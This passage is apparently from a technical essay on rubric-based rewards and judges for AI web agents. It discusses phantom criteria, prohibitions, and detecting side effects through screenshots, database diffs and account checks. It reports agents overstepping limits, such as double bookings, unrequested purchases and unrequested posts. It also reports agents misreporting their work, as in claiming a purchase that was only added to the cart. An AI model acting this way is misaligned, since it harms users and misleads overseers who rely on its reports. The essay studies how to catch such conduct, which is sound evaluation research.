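If the last item always counted, an agent that correctly reported that there were no flights would lose points for not giving a price and score 9/13, or 0.69. Awadallah and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 to select runs for training, so a score of 1.00 passes, but 0.77 and 0.69 don't. A judge that gets the condition wrong could therefore let a poor run into the training data or keep a good one out.

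Conditions are easy to check when the agent can't do the task without discovering them. An agent looking for an AirAsia seat price will see whether there are flights. But an agent can book a ticket to Boston without opening the page that lists the user's trips. If the user already has a ticket, the judge has no evidence of it and drops that rubric item, so the agent gets full marks for buying a second one. Training on that score would give the agent no reason to check the user's existing trips.

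The Universal Verifier partly deals with this through a rule that fails an agent if it didn't view everything it needed, provided the missing information is commonly known to exist. For example, an agent that has to name the top team in the NHL's Western Conference fails if it checks only one of the two divisions. The rule probably wouldn't help here, because most people who ask for a flight don't already have a ticket for it. It would be safer to give the judge the starting state, even if the generator never gets it.

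### Adding items during the run

The generator can also revise its list as the agent finds new facts. If the checkout page offers a free travel club membership that starts charging after a month, the generator can add an item about the membership, even if it had no prior information about the club.

Sentinel similarly updates its facts as the agent works, though its rules stay the same. In one of Wu and Gong's cases, the agent reads a document that partners may see, then a confidential quarterly report, and then has to email a combined summary to a partner. The agent is allowed to read either document. Sentinel records both, so it can detect that the email would send confidential information outside the company.

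A generator with access to the run might write items that excuse whatever the agent did. Rosset and colleagues solved this problem by hiding the run from the generator. A compromise would be to show it only the facts that the site displayed, without the agent's actions. Unlike a search of the finished run for side effects, this would reveal that a box was already ticked but not whether the agent left it ticked.

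The main drawback is that runs stop being comparable. An agent that opens the trips page gets an extra item to satisfy, so exploring could lower its score. When several runs start from the same state, the developer could avoid this by collecting the facts from all of them, writing one list and grading every run with it. If one agent out of eight finds the earlier ticket, each of the eight loses points if it buys another without asking. Grading would have to wait until the last run finished, and the method would fail if no agent opened the page.

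### When the agent should ask

Even a generator with access to the earlier ticket can't determine what the user wants. She may have forgotten it, want a cheaper replacement, or be buying a seat for a colleague. "Do not buy a second ticket" is wrong in the last two cases, so the agent should ask her. The same problem arises in the office benchmark from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, where a request to forward an email is ambiguous only because the inbox contains two matching emails.

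An ordinary rubric penalizes an agent for asking the user a question. The flight rubric gave 10 points for the route, fare and ticket. If it also gives 5 points for asking about the earlier ticket, an agent that finds that ticket and asks before searching for fares earns 5 out of 15, or 0.33, while an agent that buys without asking earns 10 out of 15, or 0.67. To fix this, the route, fare and ticket items must also be conditional, so that they are left out of the score until the user has answered. The agent that asked would then earn 5 out of 5.

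Under Rosset and colleagues' scoring rules, an agent succeeds if it asks for information missing from an under-specified task, but fails if it stops before a purchase the user has already authorized. The judge therefore has to decide whether the agent needed to ask.

*LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, argues that an agent should ask only when the information is worth more than the interruption costs. In the simplest case, where the answer would prevent the mistake, this means asking when

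p × L > c

where p is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose the ticket costs $300 and can't be refunded. If half of the users with an earlier ticket wouldn't want another, guessing costs $150 on average, which easily justifies a question. If only one user in a thousand without an earlier ticket would object to the purchase, guessing costs 30 cents, and asking is mostly a nuisance. *LHAW* doesn't measure c, which probably varies a lot between users.

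A rubric item that rewards only asking would produce too many questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including clear ones. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed a lot in accuracy. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask useful questions about software tasks matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

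*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that asking the user about the goal of a long task loses nearly all its value once the agent has done 10% of the work, while asking about missing inputs stays useful until about halfway. None of the leading models it tested tended to ask at the best time. In the flight example, asking about the second ticket should still be worthwhile up to the payment, because nothing before that is hard to undo.

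A judge also has to distinguish a question from a refusal, because a refusal leaves the user with neither a ticket nor a way to continue. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for managing software systems, people labeled 51 cases in which an agent had stopped to ask a question. The language-model judge classified six of them as refusals.

Users don't always have an answer ready. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that agents wrongly assume people already have well-formed preferences, and should help users form them. The user may not know whether she wants the second ticket until she hears that it is $90 cheaper and that the first is refundable, so a good question would include both facts.

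To use any of this in training, a developer needs someone to answer the agent's questions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter left the user out of their simulation because many agents work in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome. So the agent that deleted the wrong recordings couldn't have asked about them, though it could still have opened Reminders. A simulated user could answer questions, but the developer would first have to decide what that user wants, such as whether she wants a second ticket to Boston.

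## Prohibitions the user never wanted

A generated list can also include conditions the user doesn't care about. An agent that breaks one of them loses points for a run the user would have been happy with.

### Phantom criteria

Rosset and colleagues often found phantom criteria, or invented requirements, in the rubrics that language models wrote. In one example, the user asks the agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by any of the performers on Spotify. They compared a good run's scores under an early version of their rubric generator and the improved one.

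| Item | Early rubric | Improved rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Event name, date and venue | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ticket price | 0/1 | Not included |
| Link to the event page | 0/1 | Not included |
| List of performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Search for an artist on Spotify | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Song titles | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Links to the songs or artist | 0/1 | Not included |
| Total | 5/9 (0.56), failure | 5/6 (0.83), success |

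The agent earned five points both times. The three phantom items only raised the number of points available. The agent needed all three removed to reach the 0.8 pass mark that Rosset and colleagues use. With even one left in, it would have scored 5/7, or 0.71.

In another example, the agent has to find a hotel in Jakarta and the closest coffee shop. It scored 2/8 under the early rubric and 9/9 under the new one. Two phantom items made up four of the early rubric's eight points, but removing them would only have raised the score to 2/4. The rest of the improvement came from the new rubric giving the agent credit for finding the right hotel.

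These examples show that phantom items can reverse a verdict, but not how often they do. The verifier's agreement with people rose from near zero to about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. By an anecdotal estimate, rubric design produced roughly half of that gain, but the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of removing phantom items.

A bad list can be worse than no list. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with carelessly generated rubrics, though that experiment didn't separate the effect of invented items from that of other faults.

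### Why strict anchoring removes useful prohibitions

To remove phantom items, Rosset and colleagues told the generator to include only what the task requires and never to grade on information the user didn't ask for. This works well for ticket prices and links. But an agent can replace the saved card, buy insurance and still book the cheapest flight to Boston, so leaving the card alone isn't strictly necessary to the task. A generator that follows the rule literally would omit nearly every prohibition on the flight list.

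Rosset and colleagues can use such a strict rule because their verifier checks for side effects separately, after the run. A developer who wants the prohibitions in the rubric itself needs a looser rule.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a generator that also sees only the instruction but may include "the expectations a competent reader infers from the task". Among other tests, each rubric item must follow from the instruction or the type of task, and substantially different good responses must be able to satisfy it. "No travel insurance" passes both tests because airlines routinely offer insurance and an agent can decline it however it finds the right ticket.

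But a competent reader could also infer that someone looking for a concert wants to know the price, which brings back one of the phantom items. The method also reserves its strictest type of item, the hard rule, for explicit requirements, so "only one booking" would have to be a principle. A response can partly satisfy a principle, which makes it an odd way to grade a double booking.

### Forbidding changes without demanding output

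All three phantom items in the Eventbrite example require the agent to report something extra. A natural compromise would be to bar items that require extra output, such as reporting the ticket price, but allow items that forbid lasting changes, such as "do not replace the saved card".

It makes sense to treat unnecessary prohibitions differently from unnecessary demands. An agent that does only what the user asked will obey most prohibitions without trying, so an unnecessary one usually doesn't lower its score. But the agent will fail an unnecessary demand unless it happens to do the extra work.

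However, some tasks require a lasting change that the user didn't mention. "Do not create an account" forbids a lasting change, so the compromise allows this prohibition, even though it penalizes an agent that finds the lowest fare on a members-only site. "Do not accept any terms" is worse because an agent could satisfy it only by not booking. Airlines generally make customers accept their conditions before paying.

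A conditional item such as "if the site allowed guest checkout, the agent did not create an account" is better. But an agent that clicks "join" on the first page may never see the guest option, so the judge can't tell whether there was one. Some users would also pay $10 more to avoid opening another account, while others meant "cheapest" literally.

The compromise also excludes some useful items. A user may well object if an agent reads her private messages to find her frequent-flyer number, even though doing so changes nothing. To include such items, the rule would have to cover access to private data as well as lasting changes.

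Some demands for extra output are reasonable too. If the only cheap flight leaves from a different airport, the user would want the agent to mention it. Rosset and colleagues give an agent full credit for its work on a blocked task only if the agent clearly reports what blocked it, even if the user never asked for a report.

Finally, a model can reword almost any demand as a prohibition, such as "do not finish without giving the ticket price". A better test is to imagine a run that does only what the instruction requires on that particular site. If that run would violate the item, the generator should drop the item or add a condition. This test catches the reworded price demand. It also catches the ban on accounts, provided the model has the information that the site requires an account.

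The test doesn't catch prohibitions that are merely pointless, such as "do not change the site's language". These do less damage, but they can hide real failures. An agent that books the right route but misses the lowest fare scores 6 out of 10 on the original flight rubric. If it earned ten more points for obeying pointless prohibitions, it would score 16 out of 20, or 0.8, and pass.

### Other kinds of bad item

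Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, sort rubric faults into nine types, based on experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics. They call an item rigid if it is stricter or narrower than the user's request, and misaligned if it grades the wrong objective or rests on a false assumption. An item is not rigid if a reader can reasonably infer its requirement from the request, so the definition allows some unstated constraints.

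Many rigid prohibitions are sensible ideas that the model has stated too broadly. "Do not share the user's personal data" would penalize the agent for giving the airline her name and date of birth. "Do not leave the airline's website" would penalize it for completing the bank's security check on another page. It would also rule out buying the same ticket more cheaply from a travel agency. *Rubricon* (2026) helps with this last problem through its rule of rewarding what makes the answer right rather than the particular route the model took to it.

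Other items contradict the instruction. The prudent-sounding rule "Do not buy a non-refundable ticket" can conflict with a request for the cheapest fare, which is often non-refundable. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example from coding. A user asks for a program that translates database queries from one language to another and handles "all the cases", which isn't feasible. The human-written list requires the answer to admit this and define what it covers. The generated list requires particular software libraries that the user never mentioned, and leads the judge to reject the honest answer as incomplete.

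An item can also measure something close to what matters instead of what matters itself. Rosset and colleagues had an automated research agent revise their prompts, and it added a rule that items must test the exact concept in the task. For example, the number of people who work remotely is not the number of remote job postings. In the flight task, "the user received only one confirmation email" is a poor substitute for "only one new booking exists", because an airline might email the receipt separately.

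### Counting one fault twice

Suppose the flight rubric has its original 10 points, plus 5 for "no more than one new booking" and 5 for "no more than one charge". The double-booking run breaks both prohibitions and scores 10 out of 20, or 0.5. With only the first prohibition, the agent would score 10 out of 15, or 0.67, for the same mistake.

Aich and colleagues suggest removing an item and checking whether the rubric still evaluates essentially the same things. If it does, the item was redundant. They add that two items aren't redundant merely because one depends on the other. For example, a program has to compile before it can pass its tests, but compiling and passing the tests are still separate achievements.

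Both flight items should probably stay by this standard, because a site could charge the card twice for one booking. So the remove-one test can identify duplicate items, but it does not prevent duplicate penalties.

Rosset and colleagues deal with a related problem by grading each item on whether the agent acted reasonably given what it knew at that step. In one task, the agent had to find who had the longest last name among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth.

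This is fair to an agent that makes an early mistake and then works sensibly from it. But when applied to prohibitions, it could excuse the violation the item is meant to catch. The agent paid again because the page was slow and it thought the first payment had failed, so a lenient judge might call the second payment reasonable even though it left the user with two tickets.

A safer rubric would grade prohibitions on the result and group overlapping ones so that each group can lose its points only once. If the booking and charge items share 5 points, the double-booking run scores 10 out of 15, and so does a run with one booking and two charges.

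### Whether people agree on violations

Some rubric items are right only for some users, however well they are worded. "Do not enroll the user in the frequent-flyer program" would please a person who hates marketing emails but annoy one who collects miles. Rosset and colleagues describe a user who asks for a restaurant table through one booking site and an agent that finds it on another. They assume most users mainly want the table, but some might care about the site.

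Their annotation study gives some idea of how much people disagree about finished runs. Outside annotators graded 106 runs on live websites after practicing on ten runs with known answers. They saw the task, the rubric items and the run, but not the Universal Verifier's scores. They judged whether the agent had achieved the user's goal and, separately, whether it had carried out the task well. Later they saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could revise their ratings. The table covers the 103 tasks for which two annotators' ratings could be compared.

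| Question | Agreement before | κ before | Agreement after | κ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent achieve the goal? | 79.6% | 0.57 | 82.5% | 0.53 |
| Did it carry out the task well? | 72.8% | 0.45 | 72.8% | 0.40 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from how often each annotator passes a run. For the first question, the published figures imply that e was about 53% before the annotators saw the verdicts and 63% afterwards. Nearly all the changes of mind were from success to failure. When most runs fail, two annotators agree more often by luck, so κ can fall even though agreement rises.

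The annotators also scored the runs on the rubric, from 0 to 1. Their scores for the same run differed by 0.21 on average, so one annotator could easily put a run above the 0.8 pass mark and another below it.

Some of the disagreement must come from people missing things in long runs. One annotator said they had initially trusted an agent's choice of the cheapest Porsche because the agent had set the right filters, although a cheaper one was visible in the results. But seeing the verifier's reasoning reduced disagreements about the goal only from 21 to 18, and disagreements about the work stayed at 28. This suggests many annotators had different standards rather than different information.

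Standards also differ between research teams. Rosset and colleagues had an expert check 30 runs that annotators for another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had labeled successful. The expert rejected eight of them.

None of this measures disagreement about individual prohibitions, because the annotators judged whole runs using the same list. Side effects were probably very rare in the sample, since the Universal Verifier found only about seven per thousand runs by the same agent on the same benchmark. But trained annotators disagreed on a fifth of the verdicts even with the same list, so ordinary users probably wouldn't agree on what the list should contain.

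Suppose 60 of 100 users would object to being enrolled in the frequent-flyer program. A list based on majority vote would forbid enrollment, which is wrong for the other 40 users, though allowing it would be wrong for 60. A single rule works well for double bookings because nearly everyone objects to them.

It therefore makes sense to have a short default list of prohibitions that almost all users share, and to add others only based on what is known about the user. Yoshida and colleagues learn criteria from reviewers' comments and give each one a condition for when it applies and a boundary that separates it from similar criteria. For a flight booking, a prohibition on joining the airline's membership program might apply only if the user has turned down such memberships before.

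### Rating how necessary each item is

A developer could have a model rate each item and drop the ones with low ratings. Zhang and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is for things the user explicitly asked for or that any correct answer needs, and 4 is for standard requirements the user left unstated. Constraints the user probably doesn't care about get a 2, and invented ones get a 1. "No travel insurance" should get a 4, so a filter based on this scale could keep unstated constraints.

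The ratings aren't very reliable, though. Dropping every item rated 1 would also have removed about a tenth of the items on Zhang and colleagues' human lists.

Aich and colleagues use a panel instead. Each member votes on whether an item is essential, and the result is

content validity ratio = (essential votes − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of members. With five members, an item with all five votes scores 1, one with three votes scores 0.2, and one with two votes scores −0.2.

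Aich and colleagues tested this by damaging good rubrics that experts had written for office and command-line tasks. The average ratio fell as they made more items rigid or misaligned. But they damaged between a quarter and three quarters of the items at a time, and a single phantom item on an otherwise good list would be harder to detect. The panel members were also simulated experts, which GPT-5.5 wrote from the task instruction. A simulated travel expert may be reliable on whether airlines sell insurance, but not on whether most customers mind joining a frequent-flyer program.

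Asking a model what is wrong with a rubric works worse. Claude Opus 4.8 named the planted fault, or correctly said there was none, in 56.7% of cases. It recognized only 18% of the rubrics without a planted fault as sound. A developer who removed every item such a judge criticized would lose many good ones.

The panel would be more convincing if it consisted of real people who might give the instruction. The developer should ask them whether they would mind if the agent did the forbidden thing, rather than whether an item is essential. For a list about flights, the developer could reuse most of the answers across thousands of booking tasks, so this needn't be expensive.

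### Asking the user to confirm the list

The user knows best what she wants, and she can spot an unwanted prohibition more easily than she could write the list herself. But she left these conditions out because they seemed obvious. If she has to read seven of them before every booking, she will probably soon approve them all without reading them.

People may also defer to the model. After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, annotators in Rosset and colleagues' study changed 34 of their verdicts on whether the agent had achieved the goal, 33 of them to agree with the verifier. The verifier may well have been right in most of these cases, as one annotator's comments suggest. But if users are equally easy to persuade, their approval of an item is weak evidence that they wanted it in the first place.

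It would be better to ask users only about items on which people differ, such as whether the agent may open an account to get a lower fare. When no real user wrote the training task, there is no one to ask, so the developer has to choose the answer and put it in the task, for example by adding "I don't mind creating an account".

### Dropping items that good runs break

Another remedy is to collect runs that people consider good and look for items those runs break. A single such run would have been enough to find all three phantom items in the Eventbrite example. Zhang and colleagues similarly spot-checked their human lists against answers the annotators hadn't seen.

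A handful of runs may not be enough to catch a bad item. If a tenth of good runs have to create an account, there is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of 20 good runs does so, and the bad item would survive. Runs on several airline sites would help more than repeated runs on one.

The bigger danger is that the developer may judge runs by task success alone. The double-booking run would then count as good, and the procedure would delete "no more than one new booking". In the office benchmark, about 4% of successful runs on clear requests included an unauthorized change. At that rate, a sample of 20 successful runs has a better than even chance of containing at least one such run, and each could cause the procedure to delete a valid prohibition.

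So when an agent violates a prohibition, someone should look at the run before deleting the prohibition from the list. This takes some work, but it is much easier to judge a prohibition from a specific run than to judge a list in the abstract. For example, hardly anyone who saw two tickets to Boston in the user's account would say that the prohibition was the mistake.

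## Checking whether a run broke a prohibition

"No more than one new booking exists" is a good rubric item, but a judge can still score it wrongly. Suppose the agent pays, sees a slow page, pays again and stops at the second confirmation. The last screenshot shows one valid ticket to Boston. A judge that looks only at that screenshot will correctly give points for the ticket, but it will also give points for obeying the prohibition, even though the agent booked twice.

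One screenshot can prove that a ticket exists. It can also prove that the agent broke a prohibition, such as one against buying twice, if it shows two new trips in the account. But to establish that the agent obeyed, the judge needs the whole run or the data the site saved, because a second payment could be on any screen the judge skipped.

Runs can have over a hundred screenshots, so judges often work from a selection. The Universal Verifier scores every screenshot for relevance to every rubric item and keeps the most relevant few for each. This suits prohibitions better than keeping only the last few screens, but it is risky that the system can drop screenshots scoring below 5 for an item when a later one scores above 7. In the double-booking run, the half-loaded page after the first payment might score 4 because it shows so little, while the final confirmation scores 10. If the system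 dropped that page, the list of actions would still show two clicks on "pay", but the judge might be unable to tell whether the first payment had gone through.

### Searching the finished run for side effects

Rosset and colleagues use a separate search of the finished run to catch side effects. The search happens after the Universal Verifier has scored every rubric item against the screenshots and before the verifier decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal. A side effect almost always makes that verdict a failure, but it lowers the rubric score only in proportion to its seriousness.

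The search caught the agent that added a coolant sensor to the cart when the user had asked only to compare shipping. This is a weak argument for searching afterwards, although Rosset and colleagues present it as a side effect that the rubric hadn't anticipated. A model that went through the six kinds of harm from the flight task could easily write "do not add anything to the cart" for a task that only asks for information. The agent also may not have done anything wrong, since some shops show the exact shipping cost only in the cart. A better prohibition is "the cart is the same after the run as before", which would let the agent add the sensor, read the cost and remove it. A travel club that an airline offers only at checkout is a stronger case for searching afterwards.

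The search for side effects takes little compute. For a typical run with 47 screenshots and three rubric items, it accounts for only one of the Universal Verifier's 65 model calls. It also can't inflate a score the way a list of pointless prohibitions can, because it adds nothing when there are no side effects to report.

A judge without a list of prohibitions has to notice a violation unprompted. The Universal Verifier selects screenshots by their relevance to rubric items, so if no item mentions insurance, it may not select the page with the insurance box. Adding the prohibition changes which evidence the judge examines as well as what it scores.

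The judge also decides what counts as material after seeing the run, so it could penalize a cart addition in one run and ignore it in the next.

Since the search skips anything the rubric has already penalized, a developer can use it alongside the list. The list would cover double bookings and insurance, and the search would look for anything else. It's unclear how much the search would add. The Universal Verifier's error analysis recorded between 2 and 20 side effects per thousand runs, depending on the agent and benchmark. Rosset and colleagues compared only its overall verdicts with people's, so their comparison doesn't show how many side effects it missed.

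### A judge that did little better than chance

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on side effects directly. Six experts labeled 1,302 runs by web agents, recording whether the agent succeeded, whether it got stuck repeating itself, and whether it took "unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects". An agent that buys several irrelevant products along with the requested one gets the side-effect label whether or not it succeeded. The wording covers risky actions as well as lasting changes, so it is broader than a list of prohibitions.

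They then asked GPT-4o mini, acting as the judge, the same three questions. It always received the agent's actions and reasoning, and in some versions also a screenshot of the final page, a text version, or both. In the table, precision is the share of runs flagged by the judge that the experts had also labeled as having side effects, and recall is the share of the experts' side-effect runs that the judge flagged.

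| View of the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 6.6% | 31.9% |
| Text version | 7.2% | 70.8% |
| Both | 6.5% | 31.9% |
| Neither | 7.2% | 76.4% |

The recall figures are consistent with 72 runs having side effects. If the experiment used all 1,106 runs in the test set, that is 6.5% of them, so a judge that flagged runs at random would have a precision of about 6.5%. GPT-4o mini's precision was barely higher. Its recall was highest when it couldn't see the page because it then flagged about 760 runs, compared with about 350 when it had the screenshot.

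GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, and newer judges should do better. The experts may also have disagreed about side effects. A second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of a sample of runs, but that figure covers only whether the runs succeeded.

Judges also tended to believe what agents wrote about their own work. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge reported a purchase. A judge could make the same mistake with a prohibition if the agent writes "I declined the insurance" but leaves the box ticked. To catch false claims, the Universal Verifier scores the rubric once without screenshots and once with them, and the screenshots take precedence.

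### Swapped instructions

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder test of newer judges. It has 1,373 tasks, each pairing an instruction with a recording of computer work. People made the recordings, mostly using two desktop applications, and the median task has 121 steps.

The annotators wrote closely related instructions in pairs and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording counts as a good run when paired with its own instruction and as a bad run when paired with the other, even though the work in it looks competent and complete. For example, one instruction might be "book the cheapest flight" and the other "book the cheapest flight and send the itinerary to my team". A judge that grades the second recording against the first instruction should flag the message to the team. After reviewers removed doubtful cases, 523 good runs and 850 bad ones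 remained.

Because there are more bad runs than good ones, Lù and colleagues report

balanced accuracy = (share of good runs passed + share of bad runs failed) / 2

The hard split contains the 528 runs on which three open models did worst. The best judge on this split was GPT-5.5, which used the coding tool Codex to choose and open screenshots and logs. It passed 71.8% of the good runs and failed 90.0% of the bad ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the 683 easier runs, it reached 92.6%.

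The final screenshot is not enough to detect this kind of failure. In a separate experiment, a judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than guessing. With the list of actions but no screenshots, it reached 57.7%.

It's less clear how a judge should go through the rest. GPT-5.5 opened an average of about 12 images per run, roughly a tenth of those in a typical run. When it received the whole run at once, with smaller screenshots, its balanced accuracy on the hard split fell to 68.6%. Qwen 3.6 27B did better that way, at 77.6% compared with 70.4% when it chose what to open. Opening a tenth of the screenshots may be enough to find a violation, but it can't rule one out unless the list of actions covers the rest.

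### Failing a run and naming the reason

*AgentHorizon* labels 232 of the bad runs as "bad side effects", meaning the run reached the requested goal but an unrequested action created cost, risk or exposure. In one, the person in the recording completes a project-management task in Trello and Slack, then posts to an organization-wide channel. Claude Opus 4.7 graded this run as a pass, and GPT-5.5 graded it as a fail.

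Abrich cites this benchmark as evidence that side effects are hard for judges to identify, because GPT-5.5, the judge with the highest recall, correctly identified only 56 of the 232 runs (24.1%). The figure is accurate, but it counts only runs that the judge both failed and labelled "bad side effect" rather than "critical mistake" or "misunderstanding". If GPT-5.5 failed a run but called the extra post a misunderstanding, the run counted as a miss.

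Lù and colleagues don't report how many side-effect runs each judge marked as failed for any reason, but their other results set a minimum. The hard split has 301 bad runs, including 107 with side effects. GPT-5.5 passed only about 30 of the 301, so it failed at least 77 of the 107 (72%), even if all 30 had side effects. The same calculation gives at least 76 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it named the correct type for only 7.3% of the 232. Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 74 bad runs, so its minimum is only 33.

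For a simple pass-or-fail reward, the judge only has to fail the run. The reason for failing it matters when a developer wants to know which prohibition to add, or when the penalty depends on how serious the side effect was.

The false negatives are more worrying than the 24.1% figure suggests. GPT-5.5 marked 28% of the good runs in the hard split as failures. Claude Opus 4.7 marked one as a failure because the files appeared to be in a different folder from the one the user had named. GPT-5.5 did not flag this problem, and the benchmark's label did not account for it. A judge this strict could fail more good runs if a developer also gave it seven prohibitions to check.

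None of the judges had a list of prohibitions for the task, so these results don't show whether a list would have helped. The side effects are also deliberate steps that somebody carried out for another instruction, and they may look quite different from an accidental one, such as a second payment.

### Comparing the saved data

When developers control the software, a program can find changes without searching screenshots. For *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built replicas of Slack, Google Calendar, Box (file storage) and Linear (project tracking). Their program copies the database tables before and after each run, then sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified records.

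Each of the 224 tasks has assertions about what should change. An assertion gives the type of change, the table, any conditions on the fields, and how many records should match. Any other change reduces the score for the whole task to zero, however much of the work was right. The exception is a change that affects only fields the program ignores.

One task involves two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent must delete the misfiled copy, read the other, and tag it if it mentions Argentina. The agent fails if it also deletes a third file, even though nobody wrote a rule against deleting it.

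For the flight, the assertions could require exactly one new booking, for the right route and date at the lowest fare, and exactly one matching charge. A second booking would fail the count. AppWorld's tests lacked such a count, so they passed duplicate payment requests. A replaced card or canceled trip would fail as an unexplained change. These assertions apply an authorization set to the final data, which makes several of the seven flight prohibitions unnecessary.

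Pysklo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro draft each task's instruction and assertions, and often its starting data, before people reviewed the tasks. Writing assertions is much easier for a model that helped create the starting data than for one that sees only the user's instruction.

Some fields, such as the time of the last update, change during every run. *Agent-Diff* ignores these fields because otherwise every good run would fail, but a program that ignores too many may miss real damage. Pysklo and colleagues give each run its own copy of the data, which keeps other people's changes out of the comparison. With a live airline database, the comparison would also include other customers' bookings.

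A task can also have several valid results. If two flights share the lowest fare, an assertion that names one of them will fail an agent that books the other. Narrow rules can reject many successful runs. The official checks for the web benchmarks in *AgentRewardBench* passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One check required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing that name. Most of those checks don't compare databases, but a data comparison can be too narrow in the same way.

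Comparing two snapshots also misses changes the agent made and then undid, such as replacing the saved card and later restoring it. AppWorld keeps counters that increase with every write, so they would record both changes. Abrich used these counters to confirm duplicates, but the counters don't compare values, so they can't distinguish a correct edit from an incorrect one. Neither method detects an agent that only reads private messages.

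The biggest limitation is still access to the data. The developer can't access a live airline site's data, and a replica leaves things out. Pysklo and colleagues aim to match the real services only for the requests their tasks use. They treat notifications as irrelevant because the agent can't see them, but a user might object if their contacts received unwanted ones.

### Contracts for individual tools

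Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, write frame conditions for tools instead of tasks. Each tool has a contract that lists what must be true before the agent uses it, what the tool changes, and what it must not change. A program checks the contract. For example, a booking tool's contract could require each call to add one booking and leave the saved cards unchanged.

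Checking each call against the tool's contract detects tools that don't behave as described. But an agent that books twice can satisfy the contract both times, because each call did what it should. The task still needs its own limit on the number of bookings.

Each clause in a contract cites the documentation or other text it came from, if there is any. For the refuel_data tool, the two clauses about what must stay the same had no such source, so the researchers had to decide for themselves. Even for a single tool, someone may have to work out what its description omits.

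### Inspecting the account after the run

A verifier could log in to a live site after the run and inspect it. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in test environments, because screenshots may not show the contents of saved files or other hidden parts of an application. A judge model decides what to check and when to stop, and a second model operates the software to carry out the checks.

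Deciding what to check is hard. In one task, every slide in a presentation needed notes. GPT-5.4 asked for a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict, while the trained judge looked for a slide without notes and stopped when it found one. A judge checking a prohibition can likewise stop at the first violation, but it has to search the whole run to confirm that the agent obeyed.

Judges that relied on prompting alone agreed with the benchmarks' own checks of task success about 68% to 70% of the time, and the trained judge reached 74.1%. These figures do not measure how well the judges detect side effects. Wang and colleagues also note that inspecting the software can change it, so their system gets only one attempt per finished run. A verifier that opens the user's airline account should therefore have no permission to buy or edit anything.

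For the flight, the verifier could open the list of trips and count the bookings. Checking the saved card is harder because the page shows only the current card. The verifier would have to record the trips, cards and profile before the agent starts, then compare them with the same pages afterwards. This doesn't require database access, but it covers only what the site displays.

### Evidence for each kind of prohibition

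The table matches the six kinds of flight prohibition to the evidence that can settle them.

| Kind | Evidence in the run | Evidence in saved data or account pages |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Every payment attempt and the page that followed it | The number of new bookings and charges |
| Stored account data | Any card details typed, "save this card" box or profile edit | The cards and profile before and after |
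| Added purchases | The itemized price at payment, or the receipt | The items on the order |
| Disclosure of personal data | Everything the agent typed, and whether the field was required | The passenger record, if the site stored the data |
| Messages to other people | Every use of "send" or "share", with the recipients | Sent messages, if the site keeps them |
| Steps that cannot be undone | Any cancellation, and whether the agent asked first | The status of earlier reservations, but not whether the agent asked |

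Screenshots are usually enough to detect added purchases, because airlines itemize the price before the customer pays. Saved data is the most reliable way to count bookings or check for stored cards. The list of actions is better than either for checking whether the agent entered personal data, because it includes everything the agent typed, even into a form that the site later rejected.

A complete list of actions can also be evidence that the agent didn't do something prohibited. If the agent never opened the profile page, typed a card number or submitted a form with a "save this card" box, the judge can conclude without seeing the saved card that the agent almost certainly left it alone. The inference is weaker when a click can have hidden consequences, as when the agent clicks "continue" on a page with boxes ticked in advance.

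Sometimes the judge can't tell from either the run or the account whether the agent broke a prohibition. If the judge awards the item's points anyway, a bad run may pass, and if it withholds them, good runs lose points for not showing something they had no reason to show. It would be better to leave the item out of the score, like a conditional item whose condition doesn't hold, and report it as unchecked. If this happens often with the same prohibition, the developer needs better evidence, and rewording the item won't help.

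## Rewards with and without the prohibitions

Even if the judge correctly reports that the agent booked the cheapest flight but paid twice, the reward depends on the formula that combines the rubric items. Under some formulas the second ticket lowers the reward very little, and one common formula gives half marks to an agent that does nothing.

### Four formulas and five runs

A rubric for booking a flight might have three task items (right route and date, lowest fare, ticket issued) and three prohibitions (no more than one new booking, no change to the saved card, no leaving the airline's website). The last prohibition is a phantom criterion, because the user doesn't mind the agent leaving the airline's website for a security check on the bank's site, which payment may involve.

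Let S be 1 if the run satisfies all three task items and 0 if it doesn't. Let V be the number of prohibitions the run breaks, and let C be 1 if V is zero and 0 otherwise. Four possible rewards are

success only = S

average = (number of items satisfied) / 6

gated success = S × C

penalized success = S − λV

where λ is the penalty for each violation. The table uses λ = 0.3.

| Run | Success only | Average | Gated | Penalized |
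|---|---|---|---|---|
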